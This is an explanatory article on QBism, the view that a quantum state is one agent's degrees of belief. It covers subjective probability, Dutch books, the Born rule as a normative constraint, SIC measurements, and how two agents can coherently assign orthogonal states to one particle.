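# QBism and the claim that no quantum state is the correct one

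## Quantum states, probabilities and the question of a correct state

QBism (pronounced "cubism") is an interpretation of quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use to predict how atoms, electrons and light behave. Most of these predictions are probabilities, which physicists calculate from a mathematical object called the quantum state. They agree on how to do the calculation and how well the predictions fare, but not on what a quantum state is. On one common reading, it describes the particle, or at least follows from the facts about how somebody prepared it, so every particle has a correct state whether or not a physicist knows it. QBists deny that there is a correct state. They hold that a quantum state expresses one agent's degrees of belief about what she will experience if she acts on the particle, where an agent is anyone who uses quantum mechanics to guide her own expectations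 and actions. There are therefore potentially as many quantum states for a system as there are agents interested in it, as Fuchs and Stacey (2025) put it in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*.

### One particle and four states

A single particle with two possible measurement results is enough to state the dispute. When a silver atom passes through a magnetic field that varies from top to bottom, it swerves either up or down, never anything in between. This is the 0/1 measurement, with 0 for up and 1 for down. If the magnet is turned on its side, the atom swerves left or right instead. This is the +/− measurement, with results labelled + and −. Physicists call such an atom a spin-1/2 particle, and they call any system that behaves mathematically like its spin a qubit.

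A pure state of a qubit is a vector of length 1 with two components, and the brackets | ⟩ do no more than mark a vector. Four of these vectors will do most of the work:

|0⟩ = (1, 0)

|1⟩ = (0, 1)

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

|−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Physicists use the Born rule, named after Max Born, to calculate probabilities from a quantum state. In its textbook form, the probability of result j for a system in state |ψ⟩ is |⟨ψ|j⟩|². Here ⟨ψ|j⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, which for the four states above is the sum of the products of their matching components. The inner product of |0⟩ with itself is 1 and with |1⟩ is 0, so for a system in state |0⟩ the 0/1 measurement gives 0 with probability 1 and 1 with probability 0. The inner product of |0⟩ with either |+⟩ or |−⟩ is 1/√2, so the +/− measurement gives each result with probability ½. For a system in state |+⟩, the +/− measurement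 is certain to give +, while the 0/1 measurement gives each result with probability ½. Every pure state, including these four, makes one result certain for at least one complete measurement.

A physicist may also be unsure which pure state to use. Suppose she gives equal weight to |0⟩ and |1⟩. She then writes down a density operator, the general form of a quantum state:

ρ = ½|0⟩⟨0| + ½|1⟩⟨1|

The matrix |0⟩⟨0| projects any vector onto |0⟩. The general Born rule is P = tr(ρE), where E is the operator that represents the result and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For this ρ, the rule gives a probability of ½ for each of the results 0, 1, + and −. The pure state |+⟩ also gives ½ for 0 and for 1, but it gives + with probability 1, so the +/− measurement can distinguish it from ρ and the 0/1 measurement cannot.

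The support of a density operator is the span of its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. The support of |0⟩⟨0| contains only multiples of |0⟩, but mixing in |1⟩ with a weight of only one in a thousand makes the support the whole two-dimensional space. Two states are orthogonal when some measurement has a result with probability 1 under one state and 0 under the other. The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ are orthogonal, since their inner product is 0 and the 0/1 measurement has such a result. The states |0⟩ and |+⟩ are different but not orthogonal, because any result that is certain under |0⟩ has probability at least ½ under |+⟩.

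Textbooks add a rule for how the state changes after a measurement. If a physicist assigns |+⟩, makes the 0/1 measurement and gets 0, she replaces |+⟩ with |0⟩. A second 0/1 measurement straight afterwards will give 0 with probability 1, provided the apparatus has not destroyed the particle. A +/− measurement, whose result she could have predicted before the first measurement, will now give + or − with probability 1/2 each. Some physicists, following Paul Dirac and John von Neumann, regard this replacement as a physical process, a sudden jump in the particle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory*, attempts to say exactly when the jump happens and to detect it have failed.

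Two qubits can also have an entangled joint state, such as (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which does not break down into a pure state for each. The 0/1 measurement on either qubit gives 0 or 1 with probability ½, but the two results always match. A physicist who measures one qubit and gets 0 therefore immediately assigns |0⟩ to the other, however far away it is.

A quantum state determines the probabilities of measurement results, and a suitable set of those probabilities also determines the state. DeBrota and Stacey (2018), in *FAQBism*, point out that three probabilities completely fix the state of a qubit: the probability of 0, the probability of +, and the probability of one of the two results along the remaining axis. The state |0⟩ is equivalent to the probabilities 1, ½ and ½. Anyone who gives quantum states a particular status must therefore give at least some probabilities the same status, so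 whether a quantum state can be correct depends on whether a probability can.

### Probability as a degree of belief

QBists take their account of probability from the English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. It defines probability in terms of betting. *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* (Fuchs and Schack 2009) uses the example of a lottery ticket that pays $1 if some event A happens and nothing otherwise. An agent's probability for A is the price at which she would be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket. If she would trade at 70 cents, her probability is 0.7. The definition depends only on her willingness to trade, not on anything about the event itself.

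Her prices are still not arbitrary, because some combinations guarantee a loss. Suppose Alice prices the tickets for 0 and 1 at 60 cents each, and a bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of the two results must occur, so she collects $1 and loses 20 cents either way. If she had priced both at 40 cents, the bookmaker would have bought them from her for 80 cents and collected the dollar himself. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book, and an agent is coherent if her prices never expose her to one. Coherence alone yields the ordinary rules of probability. No price can be below 0 or above 1, and the price of a ticket that pays if either of two mutually exclusive events occurs must equal the sum of their separate prices.

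The same reasoning gives the rule for conditional probabilities. Take a ticket that pays $1 if A and B both happen, with the price refunded if A does not happen. The agent's fair price for it is p(B|A), her probability for B given A. Owning this ticket comes to the same thing as owning two others, one worth $1 if A and B both happen and one worth p(B|A) if A does not. To avoid a sure loss she must therefore set

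p(B|A) = p(A and B) + p(B|A) × (1 − p(A)),

which simplifies to p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B|A). Write the same equation with A and B exchanged, combine the two, and the result is Bayes's rule, here for a hypothesis h and data d:

p(h|d) = p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)

The prior p(h) is the agent's probability for h before the data arrive. When she learns d, she adopts p(h|d) as her new probability for h.

Two people can see the same result and reach different probabilities, without either making a mistake, because their priors differ. For example, a machine has a hidden setting, either red or green, and everybody agrees to assign |0⟩ to its particles if the setting is red and |+⟩ if it is green. Alice gives red a prior of ½, and Bob gives it 1/10. They run the 0/1 measurement on one particle and agree that the result is 0. Alice's probability for red rises to ⅔, but Bob's rises only to 2/11, or about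 0.18. If nobody touches the machine and ten particles in a row give 0, both probabilities end above 0.99. But someone who began with a prior of exactly 0 for red would still be at 0 after a million particles, because Bayes's rule only multiplies the prior.

On de Finetti's view, if Alice and Bob have different priors, there is no answer to whose is right. *Subjective probability and quantum certainty* (Caves, Fuchs and Schack, 2007) rests its whole argument on the underlying distinction between propositions and probabilities. "The next result will be 0" is a proposition, which is true or false. "The probability of 0 is 0.7" reports how strongly somebody believes that proposition, and is neither true nor false. One can call an agent incoherent, or find her beliefs strange, but no fact outside her makes a coherent probability wrong. De Finetti summarized this view as "PROBABILITY DOES NOT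 EXIST", a slogan that *QBism, the Perimeter of Quantum Bayesianism* (Fuchs, 2010) quotes with its original capitals.

### Chance and evidence

Most physicists would find it hard to accept that the probabilities in their own subject are personal degrees of belief. A hydrogen atom in its first excited state has a probability of ½ of decaying within about a billionth of a second. Experimenters confirm this figure by watching how the light from many such atoms fades, and the result does not seem to depend on anyone's opinion. Some philosophers account for this with objective chance, a property of the physical situation. David Lewis, its best-known defender, connected chance to belief with a rule he called the Principal Principle: an agent who knows that the chance of an event is q should believe in the event to degree q, whatever other admissible evidence she has. On this view, a probability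 can be wrong because it can differ from the objective chance.

Caves and colleagues argue that objective chance makes little sense for an ordinary coin. The chance of heads cannot belong to the coin alone, since the result also depends on how the coin is tossed. But a sufficiently exact description of the toss would determine the result, leaving no chance at all. They concede that objective chance seems to fit quantum mechanics better. An experimenter can prepare |0⟩ repeatedly, in conditions that appear to be the same by definition, and the +/− measurement will still give + on some runs and − on others. Lewis himself thought that objective chance survived only in quantum indeterminism. Caves and colleagues reply that the facts about a preparation never determine the state without some prior belief about the apparatus, and their case against objective quantum chance depends on whether that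 is so.

Objective Bayesians agree with de Finetti that probabilities are degrees of belief, but they think that evidence fixes what those degrees should be. *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* (Bandyopadhyay and Brittan, 2010) describes and rejects a version of this view in which two agents with the same background information must have the same prior. The view fits common sense, since detectives who ask how strongly the evidence points to a suspect do not seem to be asking about anyone's state of mind. In the example of the machine, an objective Bayesian would say that if Alice and Bob knew the same things, at least one of their priors was unreasonable.

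Its weak point is the rule that is supposed to pick out the one right prior. Rudolf Carnap, who made the most systematic attempt to find such a rule, ended with a family of them, which differ in how fast they allow an agent to learn from experience, and there is no logical reason to prefer any of them (see *Interpretations of Probability* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The physicist Markus Müller offers a more modest defence, which Fuchs and Stacey reproduce. He argues that, given everything an agent has ever seen, known and remembered, there should be one probability that she ought to assign. Fuchs and Stacey answer that no agent ever has such a complete inventory, even of herself, so each assignment involves a leap of faith. This shows that the ideal is out of reach in practice, but it is less clear that the ideal is empty, since a standard that nobody can fully apply may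 still rule out some assignments.

### Alice assigns |0⟩ and Bob assigns |1⟩

Suppose Alice assigns |0⟩ to a particle and Bob assigns |1⟩ to the same particle. They disagree more sharply here than they did about the machine. Alice would pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if the result is 0, and Bob would give the same ticket away. Is at least one of them mistaken?

Coherence does not determine which quantum state, if any, is correct. A go-between could take the ticket from Bob for nothing and sell it to Alice for a dollar, and Alice and Bob would together lose a dollar whatever the result. But the Dutch book argument is about one person's bets, and neither Alice nor Bob has agreed to a bet that they expect to lose money on.

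QBists say that neither Alice nor Bob need be mistaken, because a coherent quantum state, like any other coherent set of probabilities, is neither true nor false. Those who think that shared information limits disagreement say that at least one of them has relied on something unsound, because no single sound body of information could justify both states. On their account, compatible states must have overlapping supports. Those who hold that a pure state is a fact about the system say that at most one of the two can be right, whatever Alice and Bob knew.

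### Where QBism came from

QBism grew out of a collaboration between Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack at the turn of the century, but its founders did not at first hold that no quantum state is the correct one. In a 2002 paper, discussed in Stacey's *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism* (2019), they argued that quantum probabilities are Bayesian but that a scientist with maximal information about a system must, to be coherent, assign it one particular pure state. Alice and Bob could not then both have maximal information about the particle and assign it different states. By 2007 the three had withdrawn the claim, and in their last paper together they called some of their earlier statements about state preparation "misleading or even wrong". Caves disagreed with the direction Fuchs and Schack were taking, and told Stacey in 2019 that he does not subscribe to QBism.

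Fuchs and Schack first used the word "QBism" in print in June 2009. Fuchs explained in 2010 that he wanted a name for conclusions that went well beyond what he, Caves and Schack had agreed on, and that he was not comfortable attributing to the other two. The older label, "Quantum Bayesianism", had also become too broad, since many self-described Bayesians hold the objective views that QBists reject. Fuchs reports in *Notwithstanding Bohr, the Reasons for QBism* (2017) that N. David Mermin, a physicist who later became a QBist, preferred the new name because, in his view, QBism departs from other accounts of quantum mechanics as radically as cubism does from Renaissance painting. For a while Mermin joked that the B stood for Bruno de Finetti. Fuchs and Stacey now treat QBism as a name in its own right, though they also like "bettabilitarian", the word that the American judge Oliver Wendell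 Holmes Jr. coined for someone who thinks that we can bet on the universe without knowing whether anything in it is necessary.

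## The QBist case: a quantum state is one agent's set of beliefs

QBists apply de Finetti's account of probability to quantum mechanics without exception. If every probability is one agent's degree of belief, and a quantum state contains only probabilities, then a quantum state is a set of one agent's beliefs. The second premise needs justification, because the vectors and operators in a textbook do not look like a list of probabilities.

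### Three expectations and a fourth

Take the 0/1 measurement again, and score the result 0 as +1 and the result 1 as −1. An agent's expectation for this measurement, written ⟨z⟩, is the average score she expects, which equals her probability for 0 minus her probability for 1. It is 1 if she is certain of 0, and 0 if she thinks the two results equally likely. The +/− measurement has an expectation ⟨x⟩ of the same kind, and a measurement along the remaining axis, at right angles to both, has an expectation ⟨y⟩. DeBrota and Stacey write the state of a qubit as

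ρ = ½(I + ⟨x⟩σx + ⟨y⟩σy + ⟨z⟩σz)

Here I is the identity matrix, and σx, σy and σz are three fixed matrices, one for each axis. For example, σz is |0⟩⟨0| − |1⟩⟨1|. Only the three expectations vary from one state to another. Alice assigns |0⟩, so her expectations for x, y and z are 0, 0 and 1. Bob assigns |1⟩, so his are 0, 0 and −1.

Suppose Alice also considers measuring the spin in a fourth direction, halfway between the x and z axes. The Born rule gives her an expectation of (⟨x⟩ + ⟨z⟩)/√2, or about 0.71, which means a probability of about 0.85 for the result on the upward side. Coherence alone would not rule out a price of 50 cents for a ticket on that result. She can make only one of the four measurements on the particle as it now is, so no bookmaker can combine her four prices into a sure loss. But no single ρ yields all four prices, so they are inconsistent by the standard of quantum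 mechanics.

She can repair this however she likes, for example by raising the new price to 85 cents or by deciding that she was too sure of 0. Fuchs and Stacey imagine an agent who trusts his bet on the fourth direction more than the other three, because his laboratory table is a little crooked and he has more experience of measuring at that angle. He would revise his expectations for x, y or z. Once he has settled his expectations for all three, they determine the fourth.

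The Born rule also requires the squares of the three expectations to add up to no more than 1. If an agent is certain of 0 in the 0/1 measurement and of + in the +/− measurement, the squares of those two expectations alone add up to 2. Each of her bets is coherent, but no quantum state makes both outcomes certain.

Textbooks present the calculation in the opposite order, starting with the state as though it were given and working out probabilities from it. For Fuchs and Stacey, the agent starts and ends with expectations, and ρ is only a construct in between. They hold to this even for the most settled cases in physics. The physicist Leslie Ballentine once protested at a conference that surely nobody would call the ground state of intergalactic hydrogen a degree of belief. Fuchs and Stacey answer that it is one, although a great many people may share the belief.

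The equivalence between states and expectations holds in both directions, so it does not settle the matter. Someone who thinks the ground state is a fact about hydrogen can conclude that the matching probabilities are facts too. QBists therefore need a separate argument against objective probabilities, and Fuchs gave one in 2010 as an imaginary dialogue. A believer in objective probability says that probabilities show up in frequencies. Asked whether a probability of 0.75 means exactly 750 successes in 1,000 trials, he says that it does not, but that the number is likely to be close. The Bayesian then asks what "likely" means, and the believer can only appeal to probability again.

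This argument works well against anyone who defines probability as a frequency. It is weaker against philosophers such as Lewis, who hold that frequencies are evidence of chance but don't define it. Fuchs replies that events are enough by themselves, and that a chance behind each event adds nothing. Defenders of chance would say that it explains why the frequencies are so stable.

### The Born rule as a norm

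If states are beliefs, the Born rule cannot be a law that particles obey. QBists treat it as a norm that an agent should try to follow when she places bets. Fuchs and Stacey (2016), in *QBism*, compare it with the Ten Commandments. An electromagnetic field cannot break Maxwell's equations, but people can and do steal, and the commandment is a warning that stealing will probably turn out badly. Likewise, an agent can ignore the Born rule at her own risk.

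The Born rule works much like de Finetti's coherence. Both constrain how an agent's probabilities relate to one another and leave the individual values to her. If her probabilities conflict, neither determines which one she should change. But coherence would be good advice in any world, since nobody wants a sure loss, whereas the Born rule is good advice only because of the particular character of our world. *QBism Logic* (2026) accordingly describes the rule as a constraint on probabilities beyond ordinary coherence.

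### One measurement in place of three

A single measurement can replace the several used so far if it has more results. Quantum mechanics allows measurements with any number of results. Each result has an operator E with no negative eigenvalues, the operators add up to the identity, and the Born rule P = tr(ρE) still gives the probabilities. The dimension d of a system is the number of results of an ordinary complete measurement, so a qubit has d = 2. Density operators for the system lie in a space of d² dimensions, so for its probabilities to determine the state, a measurement needs d² suitable results, which is four for a qubit.

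The most convenient choice is a symmetric informationally complete measurement, or SIC. It starts from d² pure states σ₁, σ₂ and so on, written as projectors, any two of which have the same overlap:

tr(σᵢσₖ) = 1/(d + 1) for i ≠ k

The operator for result Rᵢ is σᵢ/d. Every pure state of a qubit corresponds to a direction in space, with |0⟩ pointing up and |1⟩ pointing down. The four states of a qubit SIC point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and each pair of them has an overlap of 1/3.

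An agent can now express any state through her probabilities P(Rᵢ) for this one reference measurement. The states σᵢ form a basis, so she can write ρ = Σ aᵢσᵢ for some numbers aᵢ. These add up to 1, because ρ and each σᵢ have trace 1. The Born rule then gives

P(Rₖ) = (1/d) × [aₖ + (1 − aₖ)/(d + 1)]

since σₖ overlaps completely with itself and by 1/(d + 1) with each of the others. Solving for aₖ gives

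aₖ = (d + 1)P(Rₖ) − 1/d

Next she considers any other measurement, with a result E. Its probability is tr(ρE), which equals Σ aᵢ tr(σᵢE). The factor tr(σᵢE) is the probability she would give to E if she had first made the reference measurement, got Rᵢ and assigned σᵢ as the new state, so she can write it as P(E|Rᵢ). The result is

Q(E) = Σ [(d + 1)P(Rᵢ) − 1/d] P(E|Rᵢ)

where Q(E) is her probability for E if she measures it directly. Fuchs and Stacey regard this as the clearest form of the Born rule, because the vectors and operators have disappeared and only probabilities remain.

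Alice and Bob provide a test case, with one of the four reference directions pointing up, along z. For a qubit, the weight in square brackets is 3P(Rᵢ) − ½.

| Reference result | P(0 given this result) | Alice's probability | Alice's weight | Bob's probability | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ (up) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| R₂, R₃ and R₄ (each) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For Alice, the rule gives Q(0) = 1 × 1 + 3 × (0 × 1/3) = 1, as it should for |0⟩. For Bob it gives −½ + 3 × (½ × 1/3) = 0, as it should for |1⟩. One of Bob's weights is negative, so the weights are not probabilities. Alice and Bob disagree completely about the 0/1 measurement, but their probabilities for the reference measurement are fairly ordinary, and both give R₂, R₃ and R₄ some chance of occurring.

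Ordinary probability theory seems to give a different answer. The law of total probability multiplies the probability of each reference result by the probability of 0 given that result, then adds the products. For Alice, the total is ½ × 1 + 3 × (1/6 × 1/3) = 2/3, whereas the Born rule gave 1.

Alice can coherently hold both probabilities because they apply to different experiments. She assigns 2/3 to the result 0 if she makes the reference measurement before the 0/1 measurement. A bookmaker can then settle tickets on both measurements, and any price other than 2/3 for a ticket on 0 would expose her to a sure loss. She assigns 1 to 0 if she skips the reference measurement. There is then no reference result to settle a conditional ticket, so holding both probabilities doesn't expose her to a Dutch book.

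Setting them equal would take the extra assumption that it makes no difference whether anybody performs the reference measurement. Fuchs (2023), in *QBism, Where Next?*, points out that this is an assumption of physics and that classical physics satisfies it. There, an ideal reference measurement reveals a condition the system was already in, and skipping the measurement leaves that condition unchanged. No choice of reference measurement makes the assumption hold for a quantum system. Fuchs takes this to support the physicist Asher Peres's dictum that "unperformed experiments have no results".

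The formula requires a SIC, and as of December 2025 nobody had proved that SICs exist in every dimension. Researchers had found them in every dimension from 2 to 196 and in some higher dimensions up to 45,372. The philosophical argument does not depend on SICs, because less symmetrical reference measurements exist in every dimension and give a longer version of the same rule. SICs still matter because, according to Fuchs, no other reference measurement brings the Born rule closer to the law of total probability, so the remaining difference measures how far the quantum world departs from the classical one.

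The reformulation shows that a quantum state has no content beyond a set of probabilities, but not that those probabilities are personal. Someone who believes in objective chance could write the same equation and interpret every term as a chance.

### Devices and time evolution

In the equation, the P(Rᵢ) represent the state and the P(E|Rᵢ) represent the measuring device. For the result 0 of the 0/1 measurement, the P(E|Rᵢ) are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and these numbers fully determine the operator for that result. If all probabilities are personal, then so is the judgment that a particular laboratory device carries out the 0/1 measurement.

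This sets QBists apart from Niels Bohr, who insisted that physicists must describe their instruments in plain, unambiguous language so that they can tell others exactly what they did. Fuchs replies that experimenters identify a device through calibration and statistical analysis, which depend on their priors. His example is a quantum teleportation experiment that looks simple in a diagram but needs more than 500 mirrors and lenses. The same reasoning applies to the devices that prepare particles, so two agents can assign orthogonal states to the same particle.

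The change of a state over time is a personal judgment too. Physicists represent the evolution of an isolated system by a unitary operator U, which turns ρ into UρU†. An agent's probability for the reference result Rⱼ after the change is tr(UρU†Rⱼ), which equals tr(ρU†RⱼU), her present probability for a different measurement with the operators U†RⱼU. For example, if Alice believes that a magnetic field will turn |0⟩ into |+⟩, she bets on + after the field exactly as she would bet on 0 before it. Her choice of U therefore amounts to a table of conditional probabilities, and the Schrödinger equation, which governs the evolution, becomes a special case of the Born rule.

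QBists first argued that quantum states must be information because an unknown state can be teleported but not copied. Physicists then proved that the same is true of unknown unitary operators, and Fuchs recalls that consistency required QBists to treat these as judgments too. This also rules out merging QBism with the many-worlds interpretation, which needs the evolution of the universe to be a fact about the world.

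### Certainty and surprise

Most Bayesians would agree that a probability of 0.7 can be a matter of opinion, and QBists say the same of a probability of 1. Alice, who assigns |0⟩, is as sure as anyone can be that the 0/1 measurement will give 0. Fuchs quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's observation that a probability of 1 means infinite odds, so someone who really holds it would stake her life on the event for any petty benefit. But for QBists, Alice's certainty does not imply that anything in nature guarantees the result.

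Fuchs and Stacey compare Alice with someone who believes wholeheartedly that their partner will never cheat. However strong the belief, the partner may still cheat. Likewise, Alice's assignment does not prevent the particle from giving 1. Even the claim that she is repeating the same measurement is her own judgment. She may have excellent grounds for it, such as a long series of repeated measurements that always agreed, but Fuchs treats these grounds like any other inductive evidence, which David Hume showed cannot guarantee the next case.

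This leads to an unusually radical form of indeterminism. Most physicists who think that individual results are not determined in advance still think that nature fixes their chances. QBists think the chances aren't fixed either, so in their view nothing makes an event likely. The obvious difficulty is that a second 0/1 measurement reliably agrees with the first, and QBists offer no mechanism for this. Their main dispute with those who regard pure states as facts is whether such certainty must correspond to something in the particle.

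### Results as experiences

QBists treat measurement results, as well as probabilities, as personal, so they give up the idea of a public record of what happened that two agents could agree on. For them, a measurement is any action an agent takes on the world outside herself with consequences that matter to her, and its result is the consequence as she experiences it. Opening a box of cookies would count as a measurement, although quantum mechanics would be of little practical use there. QBists regard the measuring device as part of the agent, like an artificial hand.

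Fuchs defines an agent as anything that can act freely on the world outside itself and to which the consequences matter. This includes dogs and perhaps artificial life, but excludes electrons and computers that pick their actions from a fixed table. A user of quantum mechanics is an agent who also tries to follow the Born rule, so Werner Heisenberg was an agent in 1924 but not yet a user. A team of scientists who share their notebooks might count as a single agent, though Fuchs leaves this open. No agent can assign a state to herself, because a measurement is always an action on something else.

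Wolfgang Pauli, who influenced QBism more than most of its ancestors, thought that an instrument's record was objectively available to anyone. The QBists came to reject this because they already held that the operator representing a device's result is one agent's judgment, which makes it hard to see how the result itself could mean the same thing to everyone. The Wigner's friend thought experiment, in which one physicist describes another's measurement from outside the laboratory, also led them toward this view.

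The personal reading also removes the old worry that measuring one entangled particle instantly affects the other. When Alice measures one qubit of the pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and gets 0, she immediately assigns |0⟩ to the other one, which may be on Mars. According to DeBrota and Stacey, this changes what Alice expects would happen to her if she travelled to Mars and measured the second qubit, but it changes nothing on Mars.

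### What QBists keep objective

With states, devices, evolution and results all on the personal side, it is fair to ask what is left. QBists keep four things:

- The world outside the agent, including the quantum systems she acts on, exists whether or not anyone assigns states to it.
- Results are not up to the agent. She chooses what to measure, but what then happens is beyond her control.
- The Born rule, as a relation between probabilities, is the same for every agent, although its terms are personal.
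- The structure behind the rule says something about the world. A qubit takes three expectations and not two or five, and they must lie within a ball of radius 1.

In 2010 Fuchs also suggested that dimension is a capacity of every quantum system, much as mass is a body's capacity to attract other bodies. This is a little hard to square with his later account, in which an agent whose bets are inconsistent may need to rethink the dimension she has chosen. If dimension is an objective capacity, at least one part of an agent's description of a system can be factually wrong.

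A larger problem for QBism is justifying the Born rule. *The Limit and Its Ground* (2026) examines a defence of QBism by the philosopher David Glick, who accepts that quantum mechanics is a normative theory and holds that it gives agents real reasons to bet one way rather than another. The paper notes that QBists cannot justify the rule by pointing to objective frequencies. It adds that Glick admits they cannot yet say why our world makes it the right rule, so for now its authority is a brute fact.

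*Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) derives a general family of coherence rules that includes the Born rule, then looks for the conditions under which such a rule takes its simplest form.

### Solipsism and instrumentalism

Critics have often accused QBists of solipsism, the belief that nothing exists outside one's own mind. The charge is understandable, since QBists say that quantum mechanics concerns each user's own experiences. QBists reply that they define a measurement as an action on something outside the agent, so their theory already assumes an external world and would have no subject matter without one. The results can also surprise the agent, which would be strange if she produced them herself.

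Other people belong to this external world. Mermin argues that although he cannot enter another person's mind, what that person says and writes can affect his experience, and he can reasonably conclude that the person has experiences like his own. When Alice uses quantum mechanics, she treats Bob's report as the result of a measurement she makes by asking him a question. These replies answer the charge of solipsism, but they leave open whether Alice and Bob ever share a fact or only have experiences that seem to match.

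Instrumentalism is the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for prediction and does not describe the world. QBists also describe quantum mechanics as a tool, a manual that any agent can use to make better decisions. But Fuchs (2012), in *Interview with a Quantum Bayesian*, calls himself "realist about the reasons for one's instrumentalities". He thinks something about the world must make this tool better than its rivals, and he wants to know what it is. In 2023 he compared the task to that of an archaeologist who finds a tool and asks what terrain its makers lived in.

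This is a good answer to the charge that QBists have no interest in reality. So far, though, they have said more about what reality does not contain than about what it does. They do suggest that the world is unfinished and that each measurement adds something new to it. Fuchs concedes that QBists have only a glimmer of what this means, and he would rather admit that than guess prematurely.

### The exchange with Markus Müller

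In a private message of January 2016, Müller claimed that an agent's total evidence fixes one correct probability. Let x be that evidence, including her earlier probability assignments, and let y be her future experiences. Müller argued that the correct assignment is P(y|x), because the agent must assign something and has only x to go on. If he is right, Alice and Bob can disagree without either being at fault only because their histories differ, and the dispute between objective and personal Bayesians largely disappears.

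Fuchs printed the message without Müller's name in *Notwithstanding Bohr, the Reasons for QBism*, and he and Stacey returned to it in 2025. Beyond the practical point that nobody can list all her experiences, they doubt that there is any complete x to list. If the world itself is unfinished, as they suspect, an agent's beliefs need not form a finished whole. Their idea that every assignment involves a leap of faith comes from William James and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. The agent must follow the rules of probability but is not required to make any particular assignment.

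The reply depends on a picture of the world that Müller need not accept, and it leaves part of his point unanswered. His x is only the evidence the agent has at the moment, and even incomplete evidence might support one assignment better than all others. The QBists need to show that no rule derives a single assignment from such evidence. Past attempts to find one, including Carnap's, have failed, which supports their claim but doesn't prove it.

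Müller has since looked for such a rule in a research programme called Algorithmic Idealism, which starts from the question of what an agent should expect to experience next. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that P(y|x) in this programme expresses what the agent should rationally believe about her private future. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the programme as active research, not a settled solution, so the programme does not yet supply the single correct assignment that the objection requires.

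Fuchs and Stacey gave another QBist argument against correct states in 2016. Suppose that the right state is the one an agent would assign if she had all the information. Alice holds one qubit of an entangled pair, and Bob, far away, measures the other and gets 0. Just before his measurement, the right probability for Alice to get 0 was ½, and now it is 1. Her bets on her qubit have become wrong because of something that happened far away. Fuchs and Stacey say that this is action at a distance, whatever one calls it, and that only personal states avoid it.

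The argument is strong against people who hold that quantum states are information and that one of them is correct for everybody. It does not apply to Müller's version, because his x contains only what Alice has experienced, which does not include Bob's result until the news reaches her.

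## How two agents can assign orthogonal states to one system

QBists describe two ways in which Alice could assign |0⟩ to a particle and Bob |1⟩ without either being careless. Alice and Bob may agree on the design of a device but disagree about the initial state of one of its parts. Or they may start with overlapping states, see the same result, and update to orthogonal states because of it.

### A device that prepares particles

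Caves and colleagues start from a standard way of preparing |0⟩. A particle enters in some pure state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of 0 and 1. A magnet sends the |0⟩ and |1⟩ parts along different paths. The experimenter detects which path the particle is on without destroying it, and flips its spin if it is on the |1⟩ path. The particle leaves in |0⟩ whatever state it entered in.

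The device also works if nobody looks at the path. A second qubit, the apparatus, can record it instead, and two controlled-NOT gates carry out the operation. A controlled-NOT gate swaps 0 and 1 on one qubit, the target, if another qubit, the control, is 1, and does nothing if the control is 0. When the state of the qubits is a sum of several terms, the gate acts on each term separately. The system controls the apparatus in the first gate, and the apparatus controls the system in the second.

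Suppose that the apparatus starts in |0⟩. With the system written first in each pair, the joint state develops like this:

Start: α|00⟩ + β|10⟩

After the first gate: α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

After the second gate: α|00⟩ + β|01⟩ = |0⟩(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)

The system leaves in |0⟩, and α and β now belong to the apparatus. If the apparatus starts in |1⟩ instead, the same gates give a different result:

Start: α|01⟩ + β|11⟩

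After the first gate: α|01⟩ + β|10⟩

After the second gate: α|11⟩ + β|10⟩ = |1⟩(β|0⟩ + α|1⟩)

The system now leaves in |1⟩. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same circuit diagram and agree on what each gate does, but Alice assigns |0⟩ to the apparatus at the start and Bob assigns |1⟩. Both do the calculation correctly, and they assign orthogonal states to every particle that comes out.

The system leaves in the apparatus's initial state when that state is |0⟩ or |1⟩. Caves and colleagues say this holds for every initial state of the apparatus, but it does not. If the system enters in |0⟩ and the apparatus starts in |+⟩, the two gates leave the pair in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. A third gate, with the system as control again, would make the claim true in general. The error does not affect their argument, which needs only |0⟩ and |1⟩.

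### Do the facts about a device fix the state it prepares?

Caves and colleagues argue that facts about a device never fix the state it prepares. Many physicists would say instead that a detailed enough description of the device, in ordinary language and classical terms, determines the state of whatever comes out of it. Caves and colleagues call this the objective-preparations view and associate it with Bohr. They reply that quantum mechanics applies to the device too, so a complete description would have to include the device's own initial quantum state, which on their view is somebody's belief.

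It may seem that Alice's beliefs cannot matter here, since the device gives the same output for every input. In general, an agent who gets result d changes her state from ρ to

ρ_d = 𝒜_d(ρ)/p_d

where p_d is her probability for d, and 𝒜_d is a quantum operation, the rule for how the process transforms states. A preparation device is the special case in which ρ_d is the same for every ρ, so what Alice believed about the incoming particle makes no difference. But she still has to supply the operation. Alice's operation for the device above turns every ρ into |0⟩⟨0|, and Bob's turns every ρ into |1⟩⟨1|. Caves and colleagues compare the operation with the conditional probabilities in Bayes's rule, which also come from the agent.

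Alice and Bob could try to resolve their disagreement by checking the apparatus first. If they make a 0/1 measurement on it and both get 0, they will both assign |0⟩ to it and no longer disagree. But this check relies on a second instrument, and QBists regard the claim that it performs a 0/1 measurement as another personal judgment. In practice, experimenters draw on experience, manufacturers' specifications and test runs, so people with similar training will usually agree. Caves and colleagues accept this, but they point out that an experimenter cannot analyse the test runs without some prior judgment, such as that the order of the runs does not matter.

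They acknowledge one difference between the device and a tossed coin. A complete account of the toss would make the result certain, whereas quantum mechanics does not allow a complete account of the device in terms of facts alone.

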